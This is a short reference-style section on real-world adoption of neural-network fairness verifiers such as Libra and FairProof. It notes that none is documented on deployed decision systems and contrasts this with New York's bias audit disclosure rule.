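### Use outside research

There is no documented case of a lender, employer or court using any of these verifiers on a classifier that makes real decisions. Researchers evaluated Libra, Fairify, FairQuant, BoxQTE and FairProof on models trained on public datasets, and none of the papers describes a certificate for a deployed system. The code for Libra and FairProof is freely available, so companies may use such tools without publishing the results. New York's law requires employers to publish a summary of each bias audit, but no similar rule requires companies to disclose a private fairness certificate.
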